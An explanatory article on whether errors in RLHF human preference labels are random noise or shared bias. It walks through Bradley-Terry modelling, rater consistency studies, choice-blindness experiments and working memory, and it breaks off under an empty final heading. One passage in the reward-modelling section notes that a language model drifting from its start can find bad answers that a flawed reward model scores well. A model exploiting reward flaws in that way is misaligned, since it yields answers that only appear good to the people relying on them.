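# Are human preference labels biased or merely noisy? How rater limitations shape the data used to train AI

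## What does a preference label record, and when is its error bias rather than noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. In the version that chatbot developers use, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. A second program learns to predict raters' picks, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers work this way because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

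Raters make mistakes because they skim, get tired, and favor a confident tone. Collecting more labels helps when these mistakes are equally likely to go in either direction, because they average out. But if most raters make the same mistake in the same direction, more labels reinforce it. A single label looks the same in both cases, so defining the difference takes some care.

### From a choice to a trained model

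Before the method was applied to text, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. They could also call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

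Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and produced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and followed three steps.

1. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Raters saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four unpacks into 6 pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine into 36. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
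3. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

The third step penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the step's goal as the average score minus λ times the drift, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a language model that drifts too far can find bad answers that score well. No human labels enter this step, so the language model trains on whatever the reward model has picked up from the raters, good or bad.

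A preference label records little. On many interfaces, raters score how much better one answer is, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic, among others, reduced the eight points to a binary signal before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open dataset with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judge each comparison, and each writes a sentence or two of justification. The paper excludes comparisons with large disagreement from reward-model training. "Chosen" also means only "better than the other answer", so the label would look the same if both answers were wrong.

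It is hard to know how closely today's commercial practice resembles any of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert also writes that many teams replace some or all of their raters with AI feedback. Most of what outsiders know about raters therefore comes from public datasets and the older papers.

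### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This relationship is easier to handle in log odds, the logarithm of the chance that A is chosen divided by the chance that B is chosen. The log odds equal the gap r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 means A has a 50% chance of being chosen, 0.41 means 60%, 1 means 73%, and 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds that one beats the other.

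Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from labels. Each label adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose, and training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41. If raters split evenly, it is zero, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

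The Bradley–Terry formula rests on three assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. First, every answer has a fixed true value. Second, a rater perceives that value plus some personal error, and picks whichever answer seems more valuable. Third, the difference between the rater's two errors is an independent draw from a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Sun and colleagues call the personal error a "bias", but under the third assumption it favours neither answer. The model can therefore accommodate raters who err a great deal, but it has no separate term for systematic error, so any that raters make must end up in the scores.

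Early work also treated mistakes as random. Christiano and colleagues saw that raters sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better, whereas under the formula the chance of a slip approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the chance of picking the better clip at 95% but still treats the two clips symmetrically. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual model of feedback as a function of a human, an example and random noise, and then spends much of the survey on the ways this model fails.

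*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the Bradley–Terry formula as a convenient local approximation, not a claim that human values really are a single number. Raheja and Pochhi add that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They also cover direct preference optimisation, a popular newer method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. This method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, so the question about raters still applies.

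### Precision and shift

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a formula that gives the lean a place of its own. Xing motivates it with an economic theory of costly attention, but one can read it simply as a description of choices:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in quality between A and B under considered judgement, meaning the choice the rater would make after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. β is the rater's precision, or how strongly a real difference in quality affects the choice. η is a shift that applies regardless of the difference in quality, for example because A is longer, is on the left, or has the format the rater is used to. If η is zero and β is the same for every comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with all scores multiplied by β.

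Low precision produces random error. As β falls towards zero, the rater's choice approaches a coin flip. Suppose one of two answers to a medical question gives the wrong dose in its fourth paragraph. A rater who checks doses has a high β on this pair. A rater who reads only the opening has a β near zero and will pick the dangerous answer about half the time.

Xing distinguishes two causes of an even split among raters that the Bradley–Terry model cannot separate. The two answers may be about equally good (Δ is small), or a large difference between them may be hard to see (β is small). The labels are the same in both cases, so the reward model fits a gap of zero in both. In the second case, even a large number of labels carries almost no information about quality, though the labels don't favor the worse answer.

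A nonzero η is bias because it shifts the choice even when the two answers are equally good. If it works against the better answer and exceeds βΔ, the rater is more likely to pick the worse one. Low precision favours neither answer, but it shrinks βΔ, so a smaller bias is enough to reverse the preference. A rater who cares a lot about accuracy and slightly about length will mostly choose correctly when an inaccuracy is easy to see, but when it is hard to see, only the slight preference for length is left to guide the choice.

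A shift in one rater's choices is an individual bias, which may not be shared by other raters. The effect on the reward model depends on the shared bias, the shift that remains after averaging over the pool of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Errors that are independent and centred on the stable preference act like extra noise, which averaging reduces. Errors that persistently push choices in the same direction remain after averaging, even if the raters never influence one another.

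A bias can shift the pool of labels even if it affects only some raters. One paper, which proposes a hypothesis about stress among raters, gives an example in which a fifth of the labels come from raters who have become 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This shifts the pool as a whole by 3 points. The numbers are hypothetical, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the bias.

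Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish shared bias from correlated errors, which people often confuse. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under the same conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of raters in a group. By a standard formula from survey statistics, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. (Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the 48 is again only an illustration.) The correlation makes the average much less certain but doesn't change the size of the average shift, which can be zero if the errors favour no side over the long run. Raters share a bias when they all lean the same way, which can happen even if their errors are independent.

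To do lasting damage, a shift must also depend on a property of the answers themselves. If every rater in a pool favours the left-hand answer, but the software puts each answer on the left half the time, the habit will roughly cancel out. A habit of favouring the longer answer won't, because an answer's length is the same on either side.

### The same vote with 101 raters

A small calculation shows how much this matters. In it, 101 raters independently judge a pair of answers, one better than the other, and the majority decides. A shift is positive if it favours the better answer.

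In the first case, the raters are imprecise and have no shift. Each picks the better answer with probability 0.60 (log odds βΔ = 0.41), but the majority picks it about 98% of the time.

If every rater's log odds of being right shift by about −0.61, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, they fall from 0.41 to −0.20, and the probability of being right falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Although the raters are still independent and each is only 15 percentage points less accurate, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

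In the third case, half the raters have a shift of +0.61 and the other half −0.61, as if half liked long answers and half liked short ones. Each rater is as biased as those in the second case. The first half picks the better answer with probability 0.73 and the second half with probability 0.45, for an average of about 0.59. The majority vote is right about 97% of the time.

| Raters voting | No shift (0.60) | Shared shift (0.45) | Opposed shifts (average 0.59) |
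|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 97% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

More raters help in the first and third columns and hurt in the second. The third column also shows why evidence that individual raters are biased does not show that the data are biased. The small drop from 0.60 to 0.59 occurs because shifts that are equal in log odds are not quite equal in probability. In the pool's votes alone, opposed biases look like slightly lower precision.

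A smaller shared shift of −0.30 is less than the 0.41 needed to cancel the raters' preference for the better answer, so each rater still picks that answer with probability 0.53. The majority vote of 101 raters is then right about 70% of the time, and adding raters helps, with 1,001 raising the figure to about 95%. But if the raters' precision is halved, so that βΔ is only 0.20, the same shift lowers each rater's probability to 0.48, which is below even odds. Whether a given shift makes the majority vote unreliable therefore depends on how clearly the raters see the difference between the answers.

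Real datasets don't have 101 raters for each pair, so the averaging has to happen across pairs. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling, an answer is usually compared with just one other answer, once. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between language models. There, 130 models shared over 1.7 million comparisons, and each took part in more than 26,000 on average. A reward model can work with so few comparisons per answer because it scores answers by their features, which pools raters' choices across thousands of similar pairs. Random errors average out across those pairs much as they would across 101 raters. But if raters tend to favour long answers, that tendency is pooled too, because length is one of the features. Xing shows that when such a tendency amounts to a fixed bonus for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly.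 The score becomes βR + b, where R is the answer's quality and b its bonus, and b can't be detected from the fit.

### Bias against what standard?

All of this assumed that one answer was better. Without that assumption, the second case above is just a pool in which 55% of people prefer the other answer, and there is nothing wrong with it. "Biased" here means biased relative to considered judgement.

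For factual questions, the standard is fairly unproblematic. The relevant information includes whether a program runs or a date is right, so considered judgement agrees with the truth, and someone can check. The standard is still an idealisation, and giving the same raters more time may not be enough to reach it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In such cases, the standard has to come from someone who knows more, or directly from the facts.

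Error is harder to define in matters of taste. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from "preference ambiguity", in which several answers may be valid because people want different things. One user may like a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. No outside fact settles which answer is better, so the standard has to be the rater's own careful judgement. A rater who picks the short answer, and would still pick it after reading both with care, has made no error, even if the next rater picks the long one. It is an error to pick the long answer because it looks like a lot of work, if reading to the end would change the rater's mind. A pool of raters who all sincerely like short answers is therefore not biased in this sense. It may represent the users badly, but that is a separate problem with a different remedy.

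Whether a label is wrong also depends on the definition's "intended criterion", which developers sometimes change. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Suppose one answer helpfully explains something dangerous and the other declines. The same label favouring the first answer could be right under the training instructions and wrong under the evaluation instructions.

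### Noisy readings or systematic error

The older view of labels is that they are noisy readings of a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe this view as holding that people have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and aggregation recovers the signal when raters disagree. They criticize the view but accept it as a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their attitudes are stable, and the interface does not distort their choices. They also grant that many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, particularly those in which one answer is clearly better. Their main doubt is whether raters always hold a stable preference.

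Some results support this view. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. The project's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group whose labels were not used for training agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so most of what they learned was not specific to individual raters.

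That is decent evidence against large individual biases, but much weaker evidence against shared bias. If all comparisons were equally hard and raters judged independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater chose the pool's favourite answer about 84% of the time, whether that answer was better or merely longer. The separate group came from the same vendors as the first, so the two groups may share biases. Defenders of the standard view can point to richer statistical models, with separate parameters for each rater or item, which Ghafouri and colleagues agree exist. Parameters for each rater capture how one rater differs from the others, but they can't detect a departure from considered judgement that all raters share.

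The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from the opposite premise. *Cognitive Science*, the part of its research agenda that deals with human supervision, takes "systematic human error" as its first problem. It lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots as possible sources of such error in the training signal. AISI assumes that outputs have a true quality which someone could know in theory, and that the AI model has more knowledge of the task than the rater. The second assumption is important because when a rater cannot tell whether a piece of code will run, β is low on exactly the comparisons that matter, and even a mild habit of trusting tidy-looking code can decide the label.

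Still, AISI offers this as a premise for a research programme, not as a finding. The items on its list also differ in kind. Idiosyncratic priors vary by individual, so they could cancel, as in the third column of the table. Limited attention lowers β but need not push labels in a particular direction. Cognitive biases and moral blind spots are likelier sources of shared bias, if the raters in a pool have the same ones. AISI wants researchers to test several remedies, including pooling the judgements of many raters, weighted by their confidence. By the arithmetic above, plain pooling would work very well against idiosyncratic priors and limited attention, but could make the effects of shared biases and blind spots worse. Confidence weights would help with those only if the biased raters are also the less confident ones.

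## How often do raters contradict themselves, and in which direction?

The most direct way to measure a rater's random error is to show them the same two answers again later and see whether they make the same choice. Few datasets allow this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets.

### The same comparison three days later

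*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember details about their users, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgements. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair used their personal details. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer as before in 51 (68.0%).

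That is low, given that participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had deliberately picked pairs that differed substantially. Choices that participants had first marked "much better" held up in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and "slightly better" choices in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The researchers then restricted their experiments to the "much better" pairs. Stronger preferences should be more repeatable, but with samples this small, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be chance. Some of the changes were also small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat.

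Ignoring ties, the figure gives a rough estimate of precision. A rater who picks answer A with probability p on each occasion makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.80, so these participants behaved like people who pick their usual favourite four times out of five. But p = 0.20 also gives 0.68. A rater who usually picks the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer, can therefore be as consistent as one who usually picks the better answer, and a rater who always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

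A repeat test measures random error and can't detect a stable bias. Dropping the less repeatable labels could make a bias more prominent. When the researchers fitted a model to the "much better" pairs, the number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights. The participants may have used these features as a shortcut, or they may really have found longer, better organised answers more useful.

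Repeatability also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality. Still, one point is a quarter of that scale, and the study by Ghafouri and colleagues would count an equivalent 25-point change on a 0–100 scale as an inconsistency.

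### Having no opinion, or forming one on the spot

Carelessness is the simplest reason for a rater to change sides. Ghafouri and colleagues add two others from research on surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The classic evidence is from 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were only weakly related. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has to score a chatbot's "You're welcome!" may also have no opinion.

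A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B when asked to pick, then give B the higher score when asked to rate both. Such a person is weighing real considerations, unlike someone with a non-attitude, but those considerations vary from one occasion to the next.

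Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can each produce random or systematic error. With a non-attitude, there is no difference in quality (Δ) for the rater's precision to act on, so the choice depends on chance or on a shift η, such as a habit of picking the first option. With a constructed preference, the type of error depends on why a consideration came to mind. If one rater has just read a rambling answer and another a curt one, they may weigh length differently, but such differences will roughly cancel across many raters. If the interface or the wording brings the same consideration to everyone's mind, the whole pool shifts in the same direction.

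Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They object to treating that preference the same way as an answer that reflects no preference, or one that changes with the wording or the order of the options.

### Similar prompts, different scores

To find out how common such answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for raters who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored prompts for harmfulness. Both datasets use scores of up to 100, so neither analysis concerns choices between two answers, and the PluriHarms scores are only for prompts.

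The team used a program that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They matched prompts by cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists are and equals 1 for identical prompts. The threshold for a match was 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, where no rater scored the same prompt twice. The team counted an inconsistency when a rater's two scores on a matched pair differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within raters.

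| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.91%) | 240 (35.66%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Both rates include differences that are not contradictions. PRISM matched cases by prompt, but the same prompt can get different answers. Keeping only cases with the same prompt and the same answer reduced the 136 cases to 65. In more than half of the original cases, then, the rater was scoring two different answers and could reasonably prefer one.

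The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts should get different scores. In one pair, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps, including names. By the definition in the paper's appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The appendix treats those cases as correct, yet they make up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning give a fairer estimate. Scores within those pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 observations, and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

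An appendix to the PRISM paper also reports that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs matched at the same 0.90 threshold were inconsistent, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 19.91% of 683 pairs. The average difference of 23.7 points seems to belong with the 54.9% rate. If only a fifth of the pairs were 15 or more points apart, that fifth would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that average. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

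### The 44 repeated answers

The clearest self-contradictions in PRISM are 44 cases in which the same person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points and the largest was 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
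| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9.1%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

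The examples are convincing. A rater with a stable preference is very unlikely to score the same greeting at both ends of the scale, and the rater who gave a 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt probably hadn't read the reply. The same neutral reply to the Kanye question can look balanced or evasive, so a thoughtful rater might well score it differently on different days.

The percentages are much less informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent and the paper does not report how many repeated answers got consistent scores. The table therefore doesn't show that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes, or even that non-attitudes are common. They acknowledge that they can't estimate such base rates.

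They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the category. For instance, all 18 cases involving generic content such as greetings were non-attitudes, while the four value-laden cases were three constructed preferences and one unsettled one. But they had used the type of content to assign the categories, so a strong association was almost guaranteed. With only four value-laden cases, this is also weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that the problem is worst for judgments about values. Greetings are probably so common in the sample because they are the exchanges most likely to recur word for word.

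It is also unclear how many of these cases would have changed a preference label. PRISM participants scored answers during live conversations, so when a greeting scored 10 in one conversation and 100 in another, the preceding exchange or the participant's expectations may have differed. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to a poor alternative both times. A much smaller change can reverse the choice if the two answers have similar scores.

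### When a change of wording moves everyone

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms most clearly show the difference between scatter and shared bias, although the paper does not use them for this purpose.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
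| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters were about equally inconsistent on the app and reactor prompts. On the app prompts, their changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the average moved by only 1.1 points. On the reactor prompts, most changes went in the same direction, and the average moved by 14.9 points. Adding more raters would average out the changes on the app prompts but not those on the reactor prompts.

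Whether the reactor result is an error depends on whether the prompts are equivalent. Both are requests to manipulate a reactor while suppressing its safety systems, but one mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output. A careful rater might still find the first more alarming. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent validation would strengthen the result. They also ran a survey with only 15 participants and found a statistically significant shift on one of two pairs of reworded items.

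### Do inconsistent raters lean towards leniency?

Ghafouri and colleagues' main claim about direction is that inconsistent raters are more permissive, which they base on a different measure from the 15-point rule. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores followed the themes to some extent.

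Ghafouri and colleagues split raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and raters with higher ratios tended to give lower average harm scores (correlation −0.65). They conclude that inconsistency is directional rather than symmetric noise. The conference abstract, listed under the title *Position*, is more cautious and does not mention this result.

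The top of the scale may produce part of the correlation. A severe rater who scores most harmful prompts above 90 has little room to vary, and will look consistent for that reason alone. Dividing by the rater's own variance partly corrects for this. If a rater squeezed all their scores into a narrower range, both variances would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay the same. But a ceiling squeezes only the scores near it, so the ratio can still change.

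Suppose two raters score five harmful prompts on one theme and five mild prompts. The severe rater scores every prompt 20 points higher than the lenient rater does, with scores capped at 100.

| | Mild prompts | Harmful prompts | Average | Ratio for the harmful theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Severe rater | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 67 | 0.08 |

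Neither rater has contradicted themselves, but the lenient one gets a ratio more than twice as high. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in the real data depends on how many scores are near the ends of the scale. The appendices don't rule out this effect, because their robustness checks apply to the earlier counts of inconsistent pairs, not to this correlation. The checks there use other similarity thresholds and replace the 15-point cutoff with multiples of each rater's standard deviation. Recalculating the correlation without the prompts that many raters score near 0 or 100 would be a better test.

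The example also shows a more basic problem, which is that the ratio can make correct ratings look inconsistent, since prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 95 looks more consistent than one who distinguishes a trivial request from a dangerous one. The negative correlation may arise partly because severe raters draw fewer distinctions.

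Random guessing could also contribute. Guesses spread evenly over the scale average 50, so they lower the scores of harmful prompts and raise those of harmless ones. If most prompts were very harmful, careless raters would look lenient even if they had no such bias. But guessing probably can't explain the whole gap. The 14 prompts in the seven matched pairs average about 55, and if that is typical, even a rater who guessed every time would score only about 5 points below average. To test this, one could compare scores on harmless prompts, which inconsistent raters should score higher than consistent raters do if they are guessing, and lower if they are permissive.

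Even if the association survives all of this, it would not show which group is closer to considered judgement, since consistent raters can be consistently too strict. It would also matter less for preference labels than for harm scores. Taking 13 points off both answers' scores doesn't change the choice between them, unless leniency favours one kind of answer, for instance by hiding the difference between a risky answer and a safe refusal.

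### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

Filtering out the inconsistent half of the raters would shift the mean harm rating by about 6.6 points, not the "over 13 points" given in the full paper's abstract. The two halves of the pool differ by 13.19 points, and removing one half moves the overall average by only about half that difference.

The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the full pool, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The paper does not explain whether 18.6% is 17 out of about 91 prompts or the combined 28 out of about 150. If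 it is the combined count, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

Some changes would occur however the raters were divided, because small panels are unstable when a prompt's scores are close to 50. The paper does not compare its results with those from randomly chosen halves, so readers cannot tell how many of the changes are due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

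Developers would also find it hard to screen out such raters in advance. The team tried to predict the ratio from 97 raters' age, education, income, political views, psychological traits and other characteristics, but almost none of these helped. In their model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and stable differences between raters for only about 11%. By this measure, inconsistency depends much more on the theme than on the rater, so dividing people into consistent and inconsistent halves is somewhat artificial. This suggests that developers would do better to look for questions that cause trouble than to look for unreliable raters.

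### When raters don't notice a swapped answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers evidence that raters hold their own choices weakly. The study recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, the next page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to explain the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

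Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In earlier research on "choice blindness", people who picked the more attractive of two faces similarly noticed only 13% of swaps at the time. One participant in Wu's experiment chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page substituted an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

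Wu argues that the experiment challenges the assumption that raters have stable preferences, but the evidence is indirect. Participants made their choices before the swap and were not asked to choose again. Failing to notice a swap shows that people don't keep close track of which text they picked, not that they would be likely to pick the other one next time. Swaps were also easy to miss because participants could not see the two answers side by side. Wu excluded nearly identical pairs, but required a difference of only a little over 10% on a standard measure of how many characters must change to turn one text into the other.

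Participants' explanations also suggest that their original choice still influenced them. Wu classified the explanations using language models, with manual checks, and found that 34.5% matched the answer the participant had really chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Another 21.0% matched the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so at least some of those who stayed silent had noticed it.

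The experiment doesn't show in which direction raters contradict themselves, because each swap presented whichever answer the participant had rejected. Wu lists repeat testing as future work. The same paper trains reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but those labels did not come from the swapped trials. The experiment does undermine the use of written explanations as a check on labels. Writing justifications, as the *HelpSteer3-Preference* raters do, may encourage careful reading. But if people can write a plausible justification for an answer they rejected a moment earlier, that justification is weak evidence that the label reflects considered judgement.

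## Does limited working memory change what people choose or only how consistently they choose?

Wu's participants rarely noticed when a page showed them the answer they had rejected, which suggests they remembered little of either text. Comparing two long answers relies heavily on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and process information at the same time. If raters choose more erratically when this capacity is exceeded, their precision (β) falls, and more labels will help. If they start to favour a certain kind of answer, the overload adds a shift (η), which other overloaded raters may share.

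### How psychologists measure working memory

Psychologists measure working memory with span tasks, in which people try to repeat longer and longer lists. In digit span, digits appear one at a time and people repeat them in order. In a harder version, they repeat the digits backwards, which requires rearranging the list as well as storing it. In operation span, people check a sum between one item and the next, and in sentence span they judge a sentence. In the related n-back task, people watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier.

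Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, analysed two datasets that include tests of working memory. In one, 522 online workers in the United States had an average digit span of 7.8 forwards and 6.7 backwards, with backwards scores ranging from 2.4 to 11. Scores on different tasks are only partly related. Among 1,507 students in the other dataset, operation span and sentence span correlated at 0.76, but neither correlated above 0.23 with a test of spatial memory. Researchers therefore combine several tasks into one score.

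People remember less when they can't rehearse or group items. *Working memory load*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist, cites psychologist Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate that people can then hold about four "chunks". A chunk can contain several familiar items, so how much a person can hold depends on what they already know. An experienced programmer may remember a standard sorting routine as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember its separate lines.

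### What comparing two answers demands

Comparing two long answers can easily require a rater to hold more than four chunks in working memory. Suppose two 600-word answers discuss whether a tenant can withhold rent, and the first mentions a notice period, an exception for urgent repairs and a risk of eviction. While reading the second, the rater has to remember these claims, match each to its counterpart, and notice that the notice periods differ. The rater then has to remember the discrepancy while checking which period is right, and finally weigh accuracy against completeness, clarity and tone.

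Raters can usually look back at the text, which reduces the burden on working memory. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, studied a similar situation in two experiments with 120 people, who copied material and could choose between remembering it and looking again. When looking again was harder, people relied more on memory, but their average memory use did not become more closely related to their capacity. Under time pressure, capacity predicted how consistently they used memory from one look to the next. Capacity may therefore matter little for a rater with time to reread and more for one in a hurry, though copying is much simpler than judging an answer.

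Overloaded raters who forget claims at random choose less consistently, but dropping a whole criterion can change which answer they prefer. Suppose answer A's greater accuracy adds 1.0 to the log odds of choosing it, and answer B's neater formatting subtracts 0.5. An unhurried rater picks A 62% of the time. If overload halves the effect of both criteria, this falls to 56%, which still favours A. Formatting can be seen without remembering anything, so overload might instead cut the effect of accuracy to 0.25 and leave the effect of formatting unchanged. The rater would then pick A only 44% of the time, and other raters who drop the same criterion will also lean towards B.

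Strombach et al. (2016) found some evidence that people simplify like this. In their experiment on generosity, men under cognitive load distinguished less between socially close and socially distant recipients. The researchers suggest that the men ignored social distance to simplify the decision. Load had almost no effect on women, which the researchers had not expected, so the result needs replication.

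### Separating noise from a change in preference

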